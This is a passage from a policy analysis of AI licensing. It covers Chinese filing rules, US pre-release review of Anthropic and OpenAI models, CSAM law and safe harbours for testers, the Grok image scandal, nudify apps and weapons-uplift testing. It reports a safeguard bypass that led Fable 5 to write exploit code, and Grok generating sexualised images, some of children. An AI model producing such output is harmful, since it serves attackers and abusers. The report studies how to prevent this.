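The CAC has also run larger campaigns. In June 2025 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and small programs that run inside other apps. The campaign targeted unfiled services, as well as tools for making fake nude pictures and for cloning voices without permission. The CAC gave no separate figure for unfiled services, so the total cannot be used to measure how well companies obey the filing rule.

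Intermediaries do some of the enforcement. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the Interim Measures took effect.

The filing rules also do not cover weights that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish for users abroad. Uploading weights to a foreign website does not count as providing a service to the public in mainland China, so the developer does not need to file the upload. If the developer also offers the model in China, the published weights may keep the refusals it trained for the Chinese review, but they do not include the service's other safeguards. Beijing could still restrict open releases by other means.

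### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that invited AI developers to let officials examine their most capable models before release. He had postponed a similar measure in May, and the signed version cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, such as finding flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners"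 to receive the model early. The test concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it would produce CSAM or help with a biological weapon.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but does not stop them from restricting a model under another law. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government in court.

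The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) pointed out that the voluntary design could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

### The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used the government's existing export-control powers. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

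On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing is sent abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

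*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns businesses that their products might call the models indirectly, for instance through software that automatically switches to the newest version. An order to one developer can therefore interrupt many deployers' services at once.

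The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The directive gave no specifics about the government's concern, and Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry, because no developer could make a model completely resistant to such bypasses.

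Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in further testing, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration. These included Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published evidence to check it against.

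On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Wingrove and Metz (2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were eligible (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

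Officials let the version with fewer safeguards return first because Anthropic could limit it to organisations that the government trusted. They waited longer to allow the better-protected version, which anyone could use. A licensing authority could likewise accept weaker safeguards in a model if the company controls who uses it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control who uses it.

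Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an AI filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers one known technique and does not measure how the model would fare against an unreported one.

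Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious bypasses and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It did not say which of these commitments the government had required. Wingrove and Metz had reported on 27 June that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the officials, so other developers could not easily learn from the case what they would need to do.

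The dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How much capability does the bypass add beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can others find it?

A licensing authority would need a similar scale to decide when a fault justifies suspension. The scale's first question would make those decisions depend on open-weight models, because a bypass in a licensed model adds little, and scores lower, if a free model already gives the same help. As open-weight models improve, an authority using this scale would find fewer faults in hosted models serious enough to justify suspension.

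The case shows how much control a government has over a company that hosts its own models. Anthropic objected but complied the same day. It had a known address, paying customers and federal contracts, and was preparing to go public. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration, or a risk that officials would switch off its models again, could have hurt the offering. Someone who has already downloaded a model has none of these reasons to obey.

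We can learn very little about misuse from this case. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 19 days, and neither side published evidence that attacks fell during that time or that would-be attackers gave up instead of using another model. The withdrawal might have prevented serious harm if someone had been about to find a broader bypass, but it might equally have prevented almost nothing while taking a useful tool away from people defending their own software.

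### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released a preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

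OpenAI's announcement described the group as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which is weaker than saying that officials approved each one. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. OpenAI said it accepted a short delay because it expected this to lead to a broad release within weeks.

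CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the company had a "green light" for a wide release. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks.

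OpenAI delayed a major product for almost two weeks without receiving a formal order. The delay is strong evidence of government influence, although a company can have its own reasons for a cautious release, and OpenAI had already spent weeks attacking its own safeguards. The case is weaker evidence about misuse than Anthropic's, because no particular bypass prompted the delay. To judge whether the delay made the model safer, an outsider would need to know how it behaved before and after the changes.

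### An unpublished framework and voluntary audits

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework the executive order required, but would not release the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classified the cyber test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

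Axios' *Scoop* (2026), drawing on people who attended meetings at the White House, reported that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the last two criteria had no clear definition. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, with no single office in charge.

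The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. A developer that planned to publish the weights of an equally capable model would therefore avoid the review, even though that kind of release is the hardest for a government to reverse. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to escape a voluntary 30-day check, so the exclusion probably won't change many release decisions. But the government gives up its best chance to examine an open-weight model before copies spread.

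According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. On 13 October, Conner still listed these as open questions, along with whether the framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The administration then turned to public promises from the largest companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that called for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulatory. It had no deadlines until early December, when the White House announced dates agreed with the six signatories. By then, SpaceX was listed in place of xAI, its AI business.

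By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on time and release several more models before receiving a report. A licence could instead require the audit to be finished before release and let the authority read the report.

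### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

Critics say these events amount to a licensing system without a licensing law. The fullest version of the argument is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. It argues that the government's steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The government set the standard, chose who got early access and influenced when the public could use a model. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to doubt that a government request was optional.

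Companies have other incentives to take part. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that the government helps choose trusted partners, so taking part can give a company a commercial advantage. Because the threshold is classified, a developer also has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. A company could decline and the scheme would become irrelevant, but Reddy finds this unlikely after the events of June.

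Officials have described the administration's role inconsistently. The White House insisted in July that it did not grant permission. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In Anthropic's case, at least, "approve" was accurate, because the company could not lawfully give foreign nationals access until the government lifted its controls, and it had no practical way to serve only Americans.

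It is less clear whether the whole arrangement should be called licensing. Anthropic had already released its models when the directive came, so its case looks more like a suspended licence than a requirement to obtain one. OpenAI did wait before a broad release, but nobody has identified a legal penalty it would have faced for refusing. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated two leading developers that summer, but not a rule that applies to every frontier model, and certainly not to open-weight ones.

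The complaint that the government acted without a statute is also only partly right. Congress gave the Commerce Department broad authority over sensitive technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it did not write the law as a safety test for AI models, so the law sets no standard for how well a model must resist misuse. The act also exempts most export-control decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional, but it would have a hard time getting a judge to decide whether the technical evidence justified withdrawing a model. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided Congress creates a transparent and fair process for using it.

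Secrecy makes favouritism easier to practise and harder to prove. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a model whose developer competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. It has a more concrete worry about the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. The Defense Department declared the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

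That history gives reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the June directive was retaliation. Amazon's finding was real, even if its importance is in dispute, and the government restored Anthropic's access within three weeks. Officials also held back OpenAI, which had signed a Pentagon contract for classified work, though with a request rather than the order they gave Anthropic. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional power to overturn them.

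The administration has presented its policy as a way to improve security without heavy regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the executive order would protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. Bove reports that officials restricted Anthropic's models because they feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. That concern was reasonable for models good at finding security flaws, and export controls let the government act at once, while a new law could have taken years. But the need for speed is a weaker defence of the framework than of the first emergency order, because officials had two months to write the framework and did not publish it.

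The case for keeping the test itself secret is stronger. China publishes its quotas and pass marks, which helps companies prepare but also lets them train a model to do well on the expected questions. A classified cyber test is harder to train for, and may keep attackers from learning which weaknesses the government considers most serious. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which models need a review, how long the review takes, what counts as failure and how a company can appeal.

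## Could a licence stop models from producing child sexual abuse material?

CSAM images are usually illegal in themselves, whatever their maker intended to do with them, while in most other misuse the model's answer is only a step towards a crime. A licence would therefore add little to the rules for users. Criminal law mostly punishes people after an offence, but a licence would require companies to act before release, for example by cleaning their training data and proving that their safeguards work. Neither the American bills nor China's filing rule sets a separate standard for CSAM, although the EU introduced something close to one on 2 December 2026.

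### What the law already forbids

In the UK, making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is a crime even if no real child appears in the image. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who fine-tuned ordinary image models to produce such material and sold the models to one another, which was not an offence in itself. The act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years, but this part was still not in force in August. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse.

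A 2011 directive requires EU countries to criminalise CSAM, including realistic computer-made images. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also bans providers from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to produce CSAM. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if CSAM is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent that outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. The AI Act's maximum fine for breaking one of its bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

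The EU has in effect imposed a licence condition, but companies do not need a licence. Each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, and officials examine them only if they choose to investigate.

US federal law forbids sexual images of real children, including pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Images of children who do not exist are harder to prohibit. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images that only appeared to show real children. Prosecutors therefore generally have to show that such images are obscene, which is a narrower legal category. The Court had ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material in their own homes.

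On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court applied both rulings to AI. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the open-weight model Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and with sending some to a minor. The court dismissed only the charge of possessing the images at home, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). PACT's *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* adds that the protection covers images that do not depict a particular child. The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In an Ohio man's case, a court rejected a First Amendment challenge before a jury convicted him of receiving and possessing AI-generated images, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports.

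The Anderegg ruling weakens criminal law where a licence is also weakest, when someone runs a downloaded model in private. It matters much less for a hosted service, because a company that generates an image and sends it to a customer is distributing it, and the right to keep obscene material at home does not cover distribution. A narrow licence condition on a hosted service would therefore have a better chance in court than a ban on what people keep on their own computers.

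### Why testing needs legal cover

Testers check whether a model will help with most crimes by trying to make it do so, but a tester who gets child sexual abuse material from a model has created it. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers and child protection organisations could not test models directly for this reason, and that most companies used "indirect and imperfect methods" instead.

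The UK has passed a remedy but has not fully put it into effect. The government proposed it in November 2025, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to authorise particular organisations to test models. Authorised testers would have a defence to many offences, including making indecent images of children and possessing the specialised models that the act bans. The Secretary of State can attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation, so the arrangement is a small licensing scheme for testers.

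The power to create this defence came into force on 29 June 2026, but the defence protects nobody until the minister makes regulations, which appears not to have happened by early December. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). AISI and the Home Office planned to consult experts on how to keep the material from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect testers' wellbeing.

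The act does not oblige companies to use the defence. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that the children's charity NSPCC supports authorised testing but wants it to be mandatory. A licence could meet that demand by requiring a test result with every application. Testing capacity would be the difficulty, because AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations, while a scheme for image generators might receive applications from hundreds of companies.

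In the United States, the best-known advocate of legal protection for testers is Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford. Federal law gives someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images a defence if they promptly destroy or report them, but this is little help to a team running thousands of tests, and it does not cover making the images. In a January 2026 New York Times essay, Pfefferkorn argued that the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which "frightens companies" away from the work (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*). She also urged Congress to hold immediate hearings on a safe harbour, a rule that would shield testers who meet set conditions (Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page).

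Offenders might claim to be testers. The British design deals with this better than a general exemption would, because the government approves each organisation beforehand, so an individual with a private collection could not invoke the defence later. In the EU, testers' legal position may vary by country. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that the new ban is subject to a "without right" defence under national law.

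### What testers can check without making the material

An authority could require a good deal of evidence before full testing is legal. Testers can check whether a service's filter blocks prohibited requests while the image generator is switched off, so a failure produces only a log entry. They can also test lawful substitutes. If a company promises that its service makes no sexual images of anyone, testers can request sexual images of adults and record how often the service produces them. Police forces or child protection bodies that lawfully hold illegal images could run a company's output filter on them and report only the score.

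An authority could also check company records to see how many users a company has banned, how quickly it responded to reports and whether it fixed known faults. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, recommends lawful tests, in several languages, that imitate how offenders behave.

Testing each safeguard separately can give a misleading result. Suppose a request filter and an output filter each miss 2% of attempts. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same attempt 0.04% of the time. If the same disguised requests get past both filters, the combined failure rate could be the full 2%, which is 50 times as high. Only a test of the complete service would show which figure is closer to the truth, and that test might produce illegal images.

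These methods are least useful for open-weight models, because testers have to examine what the model can produce without a service's filters. Testers should also fine-tune the model, because some users will. An authority licensing the release of weights would therefore need legal protection for its testers from the start, whereas one licensing only hosted services could begin with the partial tests.

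### Cleaning the training data

Developers can also check training data for CSAM before training a model. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images, with captions. Developers had used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Thiel found 3,226 entries that he suspected led to CSAM, and outside checks confirmed about a thousand. He did not view the images, but mainly compared their digital fingerprints with those of known illegal images, and a Canadian child protection centre helped verify the matches. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline, then released a cleaned version in August 2024.

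Roughly one in 1.8 million entries was suspected abuse material. Removing these entries spares the children in those pictures from having their abuse copied into another company's product, which is reason enough to do it. Removing them is much less certain to change what a model can produce, because a model can generate an illegal image without having trained on one. Developers can also leave out lawful sexual images, but that makes the model worse at some legitimate work.

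The problem continued after LAION. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, had about 36.2 million reports in 2023, of which people had flagged roughly 4,700 as involving AI, according to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026). In 2025 it received more than a million AI-related reports. Most came from Amazon, which had scanned images collected for AI training and reported possible matches with known material. The increase therefore largely reflects one company's search of its data and is weak evidence of what people were generating.

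A data-cleaning duty suits a licence well because the developer can document the scan, an auditor can repeat it from the fingerprints, and the benefit stays with the weights after download. But a scan finds only images that someone has already identified. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, added 317,101 images and videos to its fingerprint list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A developer that scanned its data once and reused it for years would miss any images added to the list after the scan. Cleaning the training data also doesn't prevent an offender from later fine-tuning an open-weight model on abuse images, as the UK government describes offenders doing.

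### Where the material comes from

The IWF publishes the most detailed regular counts. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of reports that contained such material rose by 154%, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A report may be a single web address that leads to one image or a large collection. The table's 2024 figures for items and for videos are calculated from the published growth rates.

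| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 |
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 |

The growth in video is the clearest change, and it fits the improvement in video models over the same period. If the total of 8,029 includes all the videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders are unlikely to have made a third fewer images in 2025. The counts depend on what people report, where analysts look and how much they have time to assess. AISI cites an earlier IWF study that found 3,512 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month, nearly half the IWF's total for 2025. The figures also exclude pictures that never leave someone's computer.

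The counts also do not measure how many children or offenders are involved. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that creators sometimes make large sets of images of the same child. The 491 reports of AI material were only about 0.16% of the 311,610 reports the IWF confirmed in 2025 as CSAM or as leading to it. That share may be growing quickly, because the IWF announced in October 2026 that it had found more AI-generated images between January and June than in the whole of 2025, according to a news item on the page of its *3,500 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos discovered last year* (2026).

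None of these counts gives the share of this material that comes from open-weight models, which would be the most useful figure for licensing. An image seldom carries a reliable sign of its origin after people have saved and reposted it. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* attributes many images to open-source models whose training data contained pictures of real abuse. The British factsheet mentions a web page linking to specialised models made in the likeness of 128 named victims. People generally need the weights to make and trade such models, so this evidence points to open-weight models.

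Commercial services also contribute. In 2025 the IWF found AI-generated CSAM on companion sites, where users chat with invented characters, and in advertisements on mainstream social media. Some of these businesses may run open-weight models on their own servers, so an image can come from both an open-weight model and a commercial service. Committed offenders probably make most of their material with open-weight models they control, but nobody has measured the share.

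### Grok, a failure in a hosted service

The largest known failure involved Grok, a chatbot hosted by a major company, Elon Musk's xAI. Users of X, the social network Musk also controls, can address Grok in public posts. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress or sexualise other people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures in reply. Most of the people targeted were women, but some were children.

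The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the results up to the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted. That sample would contain only about 100 sexualised images of children, so the estimate could be off by about a fifth in either direction by chance alone. The group's definition matters more than this sampling error, because it counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the 23,000 images may have been legal. The group also had to judge ages by appearance. The New York Times, using a narrower measure over nine days, estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The IWF reported finding illegal images of girls, apparently made with Grok,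 on a dark-web forum.

X first restricted image tools on the public Grok account to paying subscribers, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* notes. The British prime minister's office objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. In mid-January X announced further measures to stop users from editing pictures of real people into revealing ones. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok by then, and the European Commission opened an investigation of X later that month.

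Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case on X on 12 January 2026. It called X's changes a "welcome development" three days later but kept the case open, and the privacy regulator began its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to cut off payment services or block a site.

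Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that on 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had made no finding. After X corrected a fault in its age checks, Ofcom had set aside the question of whether X kept pornography away from children to concentrate on illegal content. If Ofcom decides that X probably broke the law, it must publish provisional findings and hear the company's reply before deciding on a penalty.

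Ofcom was also limited in whom it could investigate, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share or search for content. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that Ofcom could examine how X dealt with the images once Grok posted them, but could not include xAI in its case and had little power over images made by standalone chatbots. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that a chatbot falls completely outside the act if it lets users talk only to the chatbot, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

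A licence could have dealt with both weaknesses. It would apply to the company that generates the images whether or not anyone shares them, and the authority could suspend the image feature while it investigated. Testing before release might also have caught the fault. The campaign group estimated that about one in 200 of Grok's images was a sexualised picture of a child. At that rate, if testers had generated 1,000 images with requests like those of real users, they would have had about a 99% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one such picture. They would also have needed the legal protection that British and American testers lacked.

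That calculation overstates the benefit of licensing, because testers have to guess before a launch what users will ask for. Grok had also been on the market for two years, and the trouble followed a change that made it easier for users to edit other people's pictures. A licence granted to the chatbot in 2023 would have helped only if it required a new assessment for new image features. FRONTIER's rule on "substantial modifications" is the right kind of provision, but its examples, opening a model to fine-tuning and releasing its weights, do not cover this change.

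X's response also counts against the need for a licence, because the company acted within about two weeks under public pressure, much faster than any regulator reached a decision. But millions of images had already appeared by then, and a less prominent service might have faced no such pressure.

### Nudify apps

"Nudify" apps charge for what Grok did for free, which is to alter an ordinary photograph so that the person in it appears naked. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify websites in 2025 and estimated that together they had 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* mentions research suggesting that children, as well as being victims, create some of the abuse images in circulation. A teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate is less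 likely than a committed offender to set up a model at home, but it is unclear how many teenagers would look for another tool if they lost access to these ones.

Britain banned the supply of these tools on 29 June 2026. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or supply anything that a reasonable person would consider a generator of fake intimate images. The offence covers online services as well as software and carries a maximum sentence of three years. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on anyone without consent. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives the police guidance on the offence.

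The ban on nudify tools concerns fake images of adults, since other laws deal with images of children. A service that makes fake nude images of adults will often make them of children too, so closing it protects both. The timing is still odd, because the ban came into force before the offence of supplying a tool made for CSAM.

The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent, which is in the same article as its ban on CSAM systems, took effect on 2 December 2026. If a company offers a system intended for realistic intimate images of identifiable people, the European Parliament and Council expect it to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the forbidden purpose, so a business that uses a poorly protected image model for furniture catalogues does not break it, though the model's provider may have. US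 federal law concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not ban the tools.

No authority would license an app made to undress people without their consent, so for these apps a licensing requirement would serve the same purpose as a ban. It could still make enforcement simpler. Under the British offence, a prosecutor has to show what a reasonable person would think a tool is for, and an operator can obscure that by calling the tool a fashion or photo-editing app. If every business that edited realistic pictures of people needed a deployer licence, the prosecutor would only have to show that the operator did not have one. App stores and payment companies could check a register before doing business with an operator.

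That convenience would burden many harmless companies, because photo editors, clothes shops with virtual fitting rooms and makers of medical software would all have to apply. They would gain certainty, since the licence could specify the reasonable steps in advance instead of leaving a court to decide after a prosecution. A sensible scheme might exempt small deployers that use a licensed image model through its developer's own service, much as China offers them a quicker registration, and require full applications only from those that run and alter a model themselves.

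### The part a licence could address

A licence would have the most effect on hosted image services and the businesses built on them. An authority can test such a service as a whole, require the company to watch for repeated attempts, and switch off a feature when safeguards fail. Grok shows that misuse of hosted services can be a large part of the problem even though free models already exist. Many of the people involved used a button on a social network they already had open, and some of them would probably not have taken the trouble to run a model themselves.

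Before a developer releases a new open-weight model, the licensing authority could require clean training data and tests of the model without its outer filters. The EU regulation offers a possible limit to the developer's responsibility. Its test is whether safeguards withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", and what a provider must do about later misuse depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. A developer would then be answerable for a model whose safeguards almost anyone could get round, but perhaps not for one that an offender had extensively retrained. That standard is fair to developers, but it does not cover the specialised models that British investigators describe.

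A licence can do almost nothing about image models already on offenders' computers. AISI accepts that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run locally. Laws against possessing or trading models specialised for making this material, like the one Britain passed but was slow to bring into force, apply directly to offenders, though the police still have to find them.

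To help stop models from producing child sexual abuse material, a licence would have to cover image generators as well as frontier models and set a separate pass mark for this material. Until authorised testers can lawfully try to make the complete system produce it, the authority would be granting licences based on company records and partial tests.

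## Could a licence stop models from giving weapons instructions?

Someone who gets an answer from a model about a biological or chemical weapon still has to find materials, do difficult practical work and escape notice. A licensing authority therefore has to judge how much closer the answer brings someone to an attack, whereas for CSAM it can judge a model by what it produces. Testing for weapons risks is legally easier than testing for CSAM because testers can substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones, but it is scientifically harder because the authority has to estimate the likelihood of a rare event from those tasks.

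An authority could check whether nudify apps lose visitors after a licensing rule takes effect, but biological weapons attacks are too rare for the authority to learn much about a rule's effect by counting them. One successful attack could kill a great many people, and the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, so even a small increase in each attacker's chance of success matters.

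ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that sets out nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter. A licence could therefore help mainly against individuals and small groups.

### Measuring what a model adds

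*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names three main ways to test for weapons risk: automated tests, probing by experts and controlled trials with people.

In an automated test, the model answers questions or works through a task on a computer. These tests are cheap, so a developer can repeat them for every new version. Some test factual knowledge, while the Virology Capabilities Test uses practical laboratory problems and compares the model's performance with that of human experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes newer tests that OpenAI used in November. In one, the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. Another measured how much of a simulated laboratory procedure it could carry out alone. A high score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but not that a beginner could use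 it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the research on this gap.

In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists try to get a model's help with a dangerous project and judge how good the help is. They can notice a subtle mistake that would ruin the project but that an automated score might miss. But few people have the expertise, and two specialists may disagree.

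A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give only one group the model, and set both the same task:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

Suppose 100 people have the model and 12 succeed, while 6 out of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 6 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, so the researchers also calculate the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary if they repeated the trial:

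√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 100) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

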